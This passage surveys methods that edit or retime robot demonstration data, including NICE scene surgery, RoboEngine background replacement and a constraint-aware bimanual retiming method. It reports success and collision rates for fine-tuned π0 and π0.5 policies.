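*Improving Robotic Manipulation Robustness via NICE Scene Surgery* (Pakdamansavoji, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, 2025) describes NICE, a system that identifies the target from the instruction, then removes the distractors, changes their surface appearance or replaces them. The team fine-tuned π0 on four datasets and ran 216 physical trials for each, using up to 16 distractors.

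| Training data | Success | Hit a distractor | Reached for the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations without distractors | 47% | 38% | 34% |
| Plus some with eight distractors | 53% | 22% | 16% |
| Plus a fuller range of real clutter | 65% | 27% | 14% |
| Plus NICE edits of the eight-distractor scenes | 64% | 15% | 10% |

NICE's edits worked about as well as recording more real clutter, and led to fewer collisions. NICE would help less with the bowl because it does not move objects. If it replaced the bowl with a vase, the policy could still use the vase to locate the cup. Removing the bowl would help, but only as much as demonstrations without a bowl do. NICE never removes the target, though, so unlike OREO, it does not train the policy to act without seeing the cup.

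Yuan, Joshi and colleagues (*RoboEngine*, 2025) keep the robot and the task's objects in each image and replace everything else with a generated background. They recorded two tasks in one scene each and tested them in six new scenes. The average success rate over grasping and finishing the tasks was 15.6% without edits, 21.8% when they replaced five irrelevant objects, and 60.9% with new backgrounds. In the coffee task, new backgrounds would remove the bowl from the training images much as ARRO does, but the policy could use ordinary camera images at run time. The bowl would then be a new distractor, which the varied backgrounds might have taught the policy to ignore.

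All these edits keep the recorded action, so erasing a kettle that the expert steered around causes the same problem as masking it. If someone moves the real kettle and records a new demonstration, the expert takes a different path, which reveals that the kettle matters. Editing an old demonstration can't reveal this, so the developer must already know what is relevant.

Hu and colleagues address this problem explicitly. Their method shifts the recorded movements of the two arms in time to produce schedules that nobody demonstrated. A program written by GPT-6 Astra first identifies the constraints that the task imposes, such as opening a drawer before putting something in it, and the method does not change the timing of those steps. On a physical letter-sorting task, they started π0.5 from six situations in which the arms had made different amounts of progress. With their method, the success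 rate in the worst situation was 76%, compared with 56% for training on a mixture of three standard schedules. In tests on physical robots, policies trained with their method violated the constraints in 0% and 4% of trials, compared with 98% and 36% for policies trained on a narrow range of schedules.
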